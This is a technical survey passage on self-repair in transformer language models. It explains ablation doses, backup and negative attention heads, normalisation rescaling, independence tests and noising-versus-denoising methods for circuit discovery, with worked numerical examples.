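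Suppose the activations are 3 and 1, so that m = 2. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 2(2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2, which pushes it well past its value for the opposite answer. If the activations are 1 and −1, setting it to zero is a dose of 0. The same ablation therefore removes the signal on the second pair and more than reverses it on the first. Mean and resample ablation also give different doses on different pairs.

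Ahmad and colleagues dispute Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. They found that 68 of the 81 later units they examined responded roughly in proportion to the dose, within the range of values that occur naturally. Repair measured at uncontrolled doses could therefore look noisy even if the underlying response were regular. Their main evidence comes from one task, however, so it doesn't establish that dose explains the noise on general text. A sensible precaution is to repeat a self-repair test with more than one ablation method and report each result.

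### What a small drop means for a guarantee

As in the toy model, a small drop after an ablation can mean that the component is unimportant or that something else makes up for its loss. A large direct effect in the intact model favours the second explanation, but a small one is inconclusive because a dormant backup also has a small direct effect.

Ablating a component p together with its suspected backup b can show whether p is unimportant or backed up by b. Let L(X) be the loss from ablating a set of components X. If p is unimportant, L({p, b}) should equal L({b}). If b backs up p, L({p, b}) should exceed L({p}) + L({b}). In the toy model with s = 1, L({p}) and L({b}) are both 0, and L({p, b}) is 1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where removing the name-movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as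 the sum of their individual effects.

Joint ablation removes everything the suspected backup contributes, including what it already contributed in the intact model. To isolate its response, a researcher can instead ablate the primary component while holding the backup's output at its value in the intact model. When Gupta and colleagues did this in Pythia-12B with the heads that responded most strongly, the average loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88, so those heads had been limiting the loss. The changes in direct effect across all the remaining heads added up to only 0.07, which shows that individual heads can respond substantially even when the total change is small.

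Neither test is conclusive. A third component may have taken over if the joint loss is small, and a large loss may only mean that the ablation pushed the model into a state that no input could produce. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the loss with the loss from ablating a control set of components, which helps with the second problem.

Self-repair is also different from the failure of a removal claim. Suppose ablating a circuit should lower a margin of 4.0 by 6.0, which is possible if other components were lowering the margin. The rest of the model restores 1.5, so the margin ends at −0.5. Despite this self-repair, the model now favours the wrong answer, so the removal claim holds on this prompt. Now suppose a different circuit contributes 1.0 of the 4.0, and ablating it leaves exactly 3.0. There was no self-repair, but the removal claim is false because the other components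 were already enough to favour the right answer. Judging a removal claim therefore requires the remaining margin as well as the self-repair score.

Removing a circuit sometimes eliminates the behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ablation reduced accuracy to 0.0% for 69 of the 75 circuits found in Pythia models, and to 0.44% for the other six. This is strong evidence that the behaviour was eliminated, though only on the tested inputs.

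Rushing and Nanda argue that partial compensation is less of a problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out when their measured effect shrinks. The errors mostly concern borderline components. But if a claim about removing a component covers every input, one prompt on which the rest of the model fully compensates is enough to make it false, however large the average drop.

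### The independence test

Joint ablation requires a suspected backup. The independence test that Shi and colleagues used to check for removal doesn't, because it treats everything outside the circuit as a single block. It works as follows:

1. Knock out the circuit and record the remaining model's score on each input.
2. Record the intact model's score on the same inputs.
3. Measure how strongly the two lists of scores depend on each other. The researchers use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones.
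4. Shuffle one list many times, so that scores no longer belong to the same input, and measure the dependence again after each shuffle.

The p-value is the share of shuffles that show more dependence than the real pairing. A p-value below 0.05 rejects independence, and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues obtained these results:

| Circuit | Network | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded programs | Transformers compiled from code | 1.000 | Pass |
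| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | Two-layer transformer | 0.669 | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.01 | Fail |
| Completing Python documentation | Four-layer transformer | 0.01 | Fail |
| Choosing a later year (greater-than) | GPT-2 small | 0.000 | Fail |

The hard-coded programs provide a check on the method because their true circuits are known in advance. The induction circuit's pass is less informative, partly because its dataset contained just 40 sequences. The raw dependence score was 0.001 for both the induction circuit, which passed, and the indirect-object circuit, which failed, so it does not help interpret the induction result.

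The test also doesn't establish whether a removal claim is true. For example, the intact model might have margins of 2, 3 and 4 on three prompts, while the model without the circuit has margins of −3, −2 and −1. The scores rise together, so the circuit would fail the test with enough prompts like these. Yet the removal claim is true, because the model without the circuit always gives the wrong answer. If the model without the circuit instead had a margin of 3 on every prompt, the behaviour would be fully intact, but the circuit would pass because a constant score is independent of any other score.

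The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. With p knocked out, the toy model outputs b, which equals s. Over a mixture of inputs with s = 0 and s = 1, this output matches the intact model's, and the test correctly rejects {p}. If every input has s = 1, both outputs are always 1, so there is no variation to compare and {p} passes. Prompt sets for circuits often contain only examples that call for the behaviour, as the indirect-object set does. The test then depends entirely on how the scores vary among those examples, so even if a circuit passes, it is still necessary to check whether the behaviour remains on each one.

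## Identifying what produces the compensation

Knowing what makes the rest of a model respond to an ablation helps to bound that response. Researchers have found four mechanisms in transformers. The final normalisation step can enlarge the remaining signal, neurons can stop opposing the lost signal, heads that suppress repeated words can have less to suppress, and backup heads can attend more to the right answer. Several can operate at once, and they require different bounds.

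### Rescaling by the final normalisation step

Some compensation involves no other component. Before the unembedding, LayerNorm divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's norm. If an ablation reduces the norm, the factor falls to S′, and every logit grows by the ratio S / S′.

Rushing and Nanda worked out the size of this effect for a head that feeds only into the final stream:

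Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE, the change expected if nothing else responded, gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The last bracket is the logit that would remain without rescaling. Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, the competing token has 8, and a head contributes 2 to the right token only. Without rescaling, ablating the head would leave 10 and 8. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logits become 10.5 and 8.4. The right token's logit recovers 0.5, or 25% of the head's contribution, but the margin recovers only 0.1, or 5%. The same rescaling therefore appears to compensate for much more of the ablation when measured on a single logit than on a margin.

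Ablating a head that strongly predicts a token usually shortens the residual stream, because such a head tends to write in the same direction as other components that predict the token. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scaling factor fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. In this model, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect on that logit was positive.

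This rescaling multiplies the whole margin by one positive number, if we ignore any fixed bias, so it cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. We therefore don't need to account for it when proving that the model will stop favouring the right answer. To prove that the margin will fall by a stated amount, however, we need a lower limit on the length of the stream after the ablation. LayerNorm also rescales the input to each earlier layer, which can change what later components compute, so this effect needs its own bound.

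### Neurons that stop opposing a signal

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Together they contribute 0.3. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of the expected 1.0. The self-repair is 0.7, all of it because the neuron no longer subtracts, and no backup component has started adding to the logit.

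Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal behaviour erasure and the disappearance of that behaviour anti-erasure. Anti-erasure can happen only if the neuron is responding to the head. If some earlier component drives both the head and the neuron, ablating the head leaves the neuron's −0.7 in place and there is no repair.

They found this pattern by ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examining the tokens where that layer compensated most. On many of them, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons can account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

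However, the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. About 40% of the last layer's neurons also made small changes that largely cancelled out. A short list of neurons found on sample prompts is therefore a poor basis for a guarantee, and a proof would have to bound the response of the whole MLP layer.

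### Heads that have less to suppress

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a similar process in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name-movers in the indirect-object circuit. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier appearance of the word.
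3. It lowers the word's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely. To test how much of the head's behaviour this suppression explains, the researchers removed everything the head did except attending to strongly predicted words and suppressing them. The restricted head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across general web text.

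In the indirect-object task, the name-movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. Ablating the name-movers weakens the prediction, so the head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later head before and after ablating the three name-movers. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total change across attention heads, which excludes any compensation from other parts of the model.

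The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 suppresses a word, the word is no longer strongly predicted, so 11.10 tends to suppress it less. Ablating 10.7 therefore often makes 11.10 suppress more.

If a component can compensate only by opposing the answer less, it can restore at most the amount it subtracted in the intact model. For example, a neuron that subtracts 0.7 can return at most 0.7. This limit fails if the component starts to support the answer, so a proof must also show that its contribution cannot become positive.

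### Backup heads that attend more to the name

Backup heads copy the name they attend to, so they help more when they attend to it more. McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to trace how the name-movers affect later heads. When the name-movers copy "Mary", their output changes the backup heads' queries so that those heads attend less to "Mary". Ablating the name-movers removes this inhibition. The same output makes the negative heads attend more to "Mary".

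The exact signal that restrains the backup heads is still unidentified. The researchers tested an obvious candidate, the part of the name-movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary". Removing it from the input to the later heads' queries made little difference to most of the backup heads. The relevant information must therefore lie elsewhere in the output, where a monitor that looks only for the predicted name would miss it.

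The backup heads are already partly active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads together contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the three name-movers were removed. This increase was larger when they removed more of the name-movers. Holding the backups at their intact outputs lowered the remaining margin by 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 increase in their contribution. One plausible reason is that the negative heads suppress less when the backups copy less.

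A verifier can bound an attention head's direct effect because the head's attention shares are never negative and always add up to one. The effect can't exceed the largest value it would have if the head attended entirely to a single position. If attending only to "Mary" would add 1.5 to the margin, and attending only to any other position would add less, then the head can add at most 1.5, whatever its query. This bound assumes that the normalisation factor and the content at each position are fixed. An ablation at the last position leaves the earlier positions unchanged, but the proof must still cover changes at the last position.

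### Why estimates of normalisation's share differ

Published estimates of how much normalisation matters range from a few percent to about 30%. They use different denominators and different interventions:

| Source | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Repair due to normalisation, as a share of the ablated head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Growth in the importance of the eight backup heads that survives with normalisation frozen | About 80% |
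| Ahmad and colleagues | Largest share of three neurons' changed contribution that rescaling could explain | 4.5% |

Rushing and Nanda calculated each downstream component's change in direct effect and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. They divided that remainder by the ablated head's direct effect on each token, capped the result between 0 and 100%, and averaged. The average was about 30% in many layers of several models. This is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the repair. If a head contributes 2.0, the model restores 1.3, and normalisation supplies 0.6 of that, normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 46% of the repair. The cap also affects the average, and Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise estimate.

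Gong and colleagues measured how much more the output changed when they ablated a backup head after removing the name-movers than when they ablated it in the intact model. They then repeated the measurement with every normalisation factor held at its value in the intact model. The eight backup heads kept about 80% of this growth in effect, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Most of the backup heads' growth is therefore real recruitment, though the result doesn't show how much normalisation contributes to recovery in the model as a whole.

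Ahmad and colleagues got their 4.5% figure from a different intervention. They replaced the activation of important neurons with values from the opposite answer, or pushed it further in that direction, and followed one responding neuron in each of three models. Each responding neuron's contribution went from opposing the answer to supporting it. Rescaling can't cause this reversal, because multiplying a number by a positive number doesn't change its sign. In half of their comparisons, rescaling would have pushed the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction.

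Replacing a signal also doesn't shorten the residual stream in the way that deleting it does. If an intervention adds t times a vector w to a stream h, the squared length becomes

‖h + tw‖² = ‖h‖² + 2t⟨h, w⟩ + t²‖w‖²

When the added signal opposes the stream, the middle term is negative and the stream gets shorter at first. The last term grows with the square of t, so a large enough intervention makes the stream longer. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters when researchers delete a component, and say their audit does not apply to that case. Their figure therefore doesn't contradict the 30%.

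### Compensation as a fixed response to a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that later units always respond to the important signal at a fixed rate, and that an ablation only reveals this response.

They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For the true-or-false task described earlier, they kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they called the core, that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

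Setting a core neuron to a value v applies the dose defined earlier:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

As before, m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. The dose runs from 1 for an intact core to −1 for a full swap.

For candidate responders, the researchers looked for units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". These included individual neurons and directions within attention heads. They fixed the list before applying any dose. For each candidate they then did the following:

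1. Set the core to a chosen dose.
2. Record the margin in favour of the right verdict.
3. Replace the candidate's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there.
4. Record how much margin disappears. This is the candidate's contribution, E. A negative value means that the candidate was opposing the verdict.

The result was close to a straight line:

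E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that remains at dose 0, and γ is the rate at which the contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its γ is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal is withdrawn, and a relay if its γ is positive, meaning its contribution falls.

One neuron in Qwen, for instance, has an own value of about −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The line predicts a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 at dose −1. The measured contributions were about −2.87 in the intact model and −0.50 at dose −1. The neuron's contribution counts against the verdict throughout this range, but shrinks as the core's signal weakens and reverses.

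Of the 81 later units, 68 reliably changed with the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to this selection of units, which the researchers chose because their connection to truth and falsehood was readable.

The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth and roughly linear. It doesn't show that a straight line is the best description, because the new doses lay between the old ones. Joining neighbouring measurements or using a quadratic curve predicted the responses at the new doses better than the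 line did.

The weights can also be used to partly predict which units will respond most. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes to the stream with the vectors that each later unit reads from the stream. Units with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The comparison can be used to rank candidate units before any ablation, but it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay or predict the size of the slope. It also misses influence through attention patterns, and alignment correlates with a unit's importance in the intact model about as well as it does with the slope.

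They then tried the approach on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, treating name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights: the third name-mover, five heads classed as backups, and negative head 10.7. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two other backup heads barely responded.

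The tenth head, negative head 11.10, had a curved response. When the researchers controlled 10.7 together with the core, the response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. Head 10.7 had been absorbing much of the change. A coefficient measured while other components are free to respond can therefore be far too small when those components can't respond. In GPT-2 small, the slopes also correlated with how closely the core's output matched the heads' query weights, but not with how closely it matched their key or value weights. This fits the finding that the name-movers influence where later heads attend.

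### How the choice of ablation changes the result

The dose account helps explain why zero, mean and resample ablation can give different results for the same component. Each method uses a replacement value that doesn't depend on the unit's activations on the particular pair of prompts. The table shows the doses for two pairs, one with activations of 3 and 1 and the other with 2.2 and 1.8, when the average activation over a reference set is 1.5.

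| Replacement value | Dose on the first pair | Dose on the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: 0 | −2 | −10 |
| Mean ablation: 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Resample ablation: 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Resample ablation: 1 | −1 | −5 |

Both pairs have a midpoint of 2, but the second pair's activations are closer together, so the same replacement is a much larger dose. Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average when the reference set is balanced, but can be far from neutral on a given pair. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put head 9.9 outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs, and head 9.6 on 40%.

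With resample ablation, the measured compensation depends on which replacement happens to be drawn. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the same answer, the dose is near 1 and little changes. If it comes from a prompt with the opposite answer, the dose is near −1 and the signal reverses. Consider a counterweight whose contribution rises by 0.6 for each unit the dose falls. On the first pair in the table, it would show no compensation with a replacement of 3, 1.2 with a replacement of 1, and 0.9 under mean ablation, even though it responds at the same rate in all three cases.

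Applying the law to ordinary ablation requires some care. The researchers measured it by moving the two statements' activations in opposite directions. An ordinary ablation sets the activations to the same value for both statements, and so gives them opposite doses. Under the linear model, it can remove the true-or-false signal that a later unit receives from the core but can't reverse it, so the reversals seen under strong doses don't predict what an ordinary ablation will do.

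Ablation methods also differ in how much they disturb normalisation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation, because zero ablation often changes the length of the residual stream the most. But for some heads, all three methods changed it by similar amounts. The choice of method seems to matter less for finding backups than for measuring them. Gong and colleagues found that the documented backup heads ranked well above most others under all three methods.

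### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation recruits nothing new and only releases a response that was there all along. The toy model shows why a straight line can't establish this by itself. Take s = 1 as one input and s = 0 as its partner. The primary component p is then 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so a dose of λ sets it to (1 + λ)/2 when s = 1. The backup supplies the rest:

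b = 1 − (1 + λ)/2 = (1 − λ)/2

| Dose | p | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

This fits the law exactly, with an own value of ½ and a γ of −½. The backup compensates with a fixed coefficient, yet it contributes nothing in the intact model. It is "dormant" in that it has no output on an ordinary run, but it also has a "standing coefficient" that describes how that output would change.

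The real measurements include a similar case on a very small scale. One direction in an attention head of the Llama model has an own value of 0.002 and a γ of −0.002. Its contribution is roughly zero in the intact model and becomes positive as the core's signal weakens. Most of the stronger counterweights, however, oppose the verdict from the start, so they are better described as a released response.

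The experiment does count against a different kind of switch, in which a backup stays at zero until the dose falls below 0 and only then begins to rise. A straight line would fit that response badly because it bends sharply, and the 68 units generally showed no such bend within the tested range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other units could still have near-zero coupling in the intact model and become active only under ablation.

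A dormant backup with a known linear response is no harder to handle in a proof than an active one. If b = own + γλ on every input and the dose λ stays between −1 and 1, then b can't change by more than 2|γ| from its intact value. The measured coefficients don't justify this bound, because they are fitted to averages over many prompts and a proof needs a bound for each prompt. They also can't be added together, because in models with two core neurons, small doses applied to both produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to each alone.

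The law also holds only over a limited range. Beyond a dose of −1, the core takes values that neither statement produces, and most responses level off, with only ten of the 68 units staying on their lines. Zero ablation often amounts to a dose in this range. The main evidence also comes from one task, with the answer read at a single token, and the test on GPT-2 small covers ten heads. It is unknown whether the same description works for open-ended text.

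### Why models compensate at all

Training never requires a model to recover from an ablation, so it isn't obvious why one would. Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible reason, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer updates the prediction in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. For example, several heads might be able to copy a name. The earliest one copies it and leaves a signal that this has been done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing, so a later head copies the name. The toy backup works this way.

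Some experiments support the idea. Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to the head's own input. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added a larger multiple of the output. In GPT-2 small, the backup name-movers also copied names when given the input that the regular name-movers receive. The backups copy names on some ordinary text too, which suggests that they have uses besides replacing other heads.

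Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. Some heads respond to their own output by strengthening their effect. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have replacements, and the indirect-object circuit relies on heads in different layers doing different jobs in sequence. Rushing and Nanda present the hypothesis as speculative and suggest that it may apply to only some components.

Compensation could also be a side effect of mechanisms that help on ordinary text. Head 10.7 improves the model's predictions by suppressing words that earlier components wrongly predict will be repeated. This alone is enough to make it suppress less when a copying head is removed. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form to curb overconfidence or naive copying, but they haven't settled which. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Normalisation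 also serves a general purpose, and it contributes to self-repair simply because of how it rescales activations.

Fine-tuning does not seem to create the response. Ahmad and colleagues found the same strong counterweights in the base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, these units restored a larger share of the lost verdict in the base version than in the tuned one. A claim about the effect of removing a component therefore needs testing on both versions, even when they contain the same units.

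If iterative inference is right, any later component that can perform the same function may act as a backup, so the set of possible backups is open-ended. Bounding the eight known backup heads would then not be enough, because another component could compensate when they are disabled.

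## Why testing components one at a time misses backups

Ablating components one at a time can miss both a backup and the component it backs up, as it does in the toy model, even when every component is tested. Testing them all is a natural precaution if almost any later component could serve as a backup, and it takes little compute in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. Running the test in the opposite direction finds some of the components that single ablations miss, but it also misses some that they find.

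### Noising and denoising

Both directions use a clean input, which calls for the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which is similar but doesn't call for it. In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt repeats one of two names, and a common corrupted prompt has three different names.

- Noising runs the model on the clean input and sets a component to the value it takes on the corrupted input. The component matters if the behaviour breaks.
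- Denoising runs the model on the corrupted input and sets a component to its clean value. The component matters if the behaviour returns.

Resample ablation is a form of noising. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient, and a component can pass either test without passing the other.

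"Sufficient" has a weak meaning here. In one of their examples, a hypothetical circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head doesn't, because the neuron still lacks the word "Peace". The neuron counts as sufficient only because its clean activation already includes the information the head copied.

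Both tests can detect only components whose values differ between the two inputs. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that represents "the answer is a country", because that is true of both prompts.

### AND, OR and additive gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. The table shows each gate's output for two inputs, A₁ and A₂, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted.

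| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and changes one input to 0. Denoising starts from the bottom row and changes one input to 1. The effects of patching A₁ are therefore:

| Gate | Noising A₁ | Denoising A₁ |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 |

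The same holds for A₂. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods find both inputs of an additive gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates, but note that real backups usually make up for only part of the loss, so noising still has an effect, though a reduced one.

For inputs x and y of 0 or 1, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) is an OR gate that uses only one nonlinear step. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built this gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads and found that none of the three search methods it studied recovered both heads.

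Chen and colleagues explain why common search methods fail on such a gate when they rely on noising:

- ACDC, a greedy search, removes connections one at a time and permanently discards any whose removal barely changes the output. It corrupts A₁, sees no change and discards it. Corrupting A₂ then breaks the gate, so A₂ stays. Searching in the opposite order would keep A₁.
- EAP (edge attribution patching) estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, with every other connection intact. It finds neither input.
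- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep under a limit on their number. It keeps one input, because the other would take up space without improving faithfulness.

A circuit found by ACDC or EdgePruning can therefore be faithful but incomplete, with half of the gate left in the complement.

### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues propose running both tests and choosing the circuit C that minimises

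D(p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x̃)) + D(p_G(ỹ | x̃) ‖ p_C(ỹ | x̃, x))

subject to a limit on the number of connections. G is the full model, x and x̃ are the clean and corrupted inputs, y and ỹ are the corresponding outputs, and D measures the distance between two output distributions. For the first term, the circuit's connections carry clean values and all others carry corrupted ones, and the output should match the model's clean output. For the second term the values are swapped, and the output should match the corrupted output. The first term measures sufficiency, while the second resembles a test of removal.

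The method can be added to existing searches with little overhead. In ACDC, for example, the method adds a connection's noising and denoising effects, then compares the sum with the threshold. Comparing the circuits found by the noising and denoising searches also helps to classify connections. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to additive gates. The two circuits must be about the same size, or the comparison will misclassify some additive connections.

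Chen and colleagues tested this with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning on three tasks in GPT-2 small, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined method hurt task performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For the indirect-object task at 5,000 connections, two EdgePruning circuits found by noising differed in about 510 more connections, on average, than two found by the combined method. For EAP, the difference was about 15 connections.

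On the indirect-object task, almost every OR gate took its inputs from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. This supports interpreting OR gates as redundancy, but the practical gain is mostly in completeness. Chen and colleagues found no significant improvement in faithfulness over noising alone, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

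The combined method still doesn't search every combination of components. The ACDC version tests one connection at a time, in two directions. Suppose that the output is

(A₁ and A₂) or (A₃ and A₄)

as in a model with two identical sub-circuits of two components each. With all four clean, corrupting any one leaves the other pair working. With all four corrupted, restoring any one completes neither pair. So all four have zero effect in both directions, though a greedy search would still find one pair by discarding the other.

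Testing combinations of heads would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven, the total number of name-movers and backup name-movers.

The toy model with components p and b shows a different problem. Take s = 1 as the clean input and s = 0 as the corrupted one. The backup b is 0 on both, so patching it in either direction does nothing. Denoising p raises the output from 0 to 1 and so detects it. The circuit {p} then gets a perfect score on both terms of the combined objective:

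- With p clean and b at its corrupted value of 0, the output is 1, as in the clean run.
- With p corrupted and b at its clean value of 0, the output is 0, as in the corrupted run.

The removal in the second result appears to succeed only because b is held at 0. If b can respond, the output stays at 1, so an OR gate is a poor model of a dormant backup.

### The interaction inside a noising effect

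Real components are rarely perfect gates, so a graded version of this comparison is more useful. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives one from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M the component. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the margin when the model runs on a with M set to its value on a′. The noising effect, called the natural indirect effect, is

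NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The denoising effect, called the pure indirect effect, is

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction, INT, measures how much the effect of M depends on whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted. In the gates above, it is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for an additive gate.

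Suppose a backup head gives these margins:

| Run | Margin |
|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | 3.5 |
| Corrupted, Y(a′) | 0 |
| Corrupted, with the head clean, Y(a′, M(a)) | 0.5 |
| Clean, with the head corrupted, Y(a, M(a′)) | 3.4 |

The pure effect is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the interaction is 3.5 − 0.5 − 3.4 + 0 = −0.4. The noising effect is their sum, 0.1. The head can add 0.5 by itself, but when the rest of the model is clean, it already supplies most of that.

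Head 10.10, one of the documented backups in GPT-2 small, has nearly these values. Its pure effect is 0.481 and its interaction is −0.368, which leaves a noising effect of 0.113. Among the 144 heads, it ranks 4th by pure effect and 20th by noising effect.

### When the interaction must be small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also relate the interaction to curvature. Let z be the residual stream that M writes to, and let Y = Ψ(z) describe everything the model computes from it. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, and δ_B the change in everything else in the stream. Then

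INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of Ψ over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖

with the maximum taken over the same parallelogram. The interaction can be large only if the component changes a lot, the rest of the stream changes a lot, and the downstream computation curves between the two states.

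A one-dimensional example shows how the interaction depends on curvature. Let Ψ(z) = 2z − z²/2, and let M and the rest of the stream each contribute 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean one. The pure effect of M is Ψ(1) − Ψ(0) = 1.5, and its noising effect is Ψ(2) − Ψ(1) = 0.5. The interaction is therefore −1, which equals the second derivative, −1, times the two changes of 1. The effect of M shrinks because the curve flattens as z grows.

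The bound applies to transformers built from smooth operations such as softmax, LayerNorm and the GELU activation. A guarantee could use this bound, but would need to limit the curvature for every pair of inputs the guarantee covers, not just for sampled pairs.

A bound of zero doesn't rule out a backup either. If a component has the same value on the clean and corrupted inputs, as b does in the toy model, δ_M and the interaction are both 0. Gong and colleagues prove the related result that scores for individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

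### Interactions within a group

To find a dormant backup, a researcher has to consider components together. Let Y(S) now mean the margin on the clean input with every component in the set S noised. For two components A and B, the joint loss is

Y(∅) − Y({A, B}) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The last term is the cross-interaction. It is how much the noising effect of either component changes once the other is already ablated.

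For a larger group C, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

where the first sum covers every component M in C and the second covers every subset T of two or more components. A group of eleven has 2,036 such subsets. Measuring the joint loss gives their total effect in a single experiment, but testing components individually reveals none of these terms.

In the toy model, where the output drops only when p and b are both ablated, the cross-interaction of p and b (xINT) is +1, but the interaction of p with the rest of the model (INT) is −1. Redundancy therefore makes xINT positive and INT negative, so the signs are easy to confuse.

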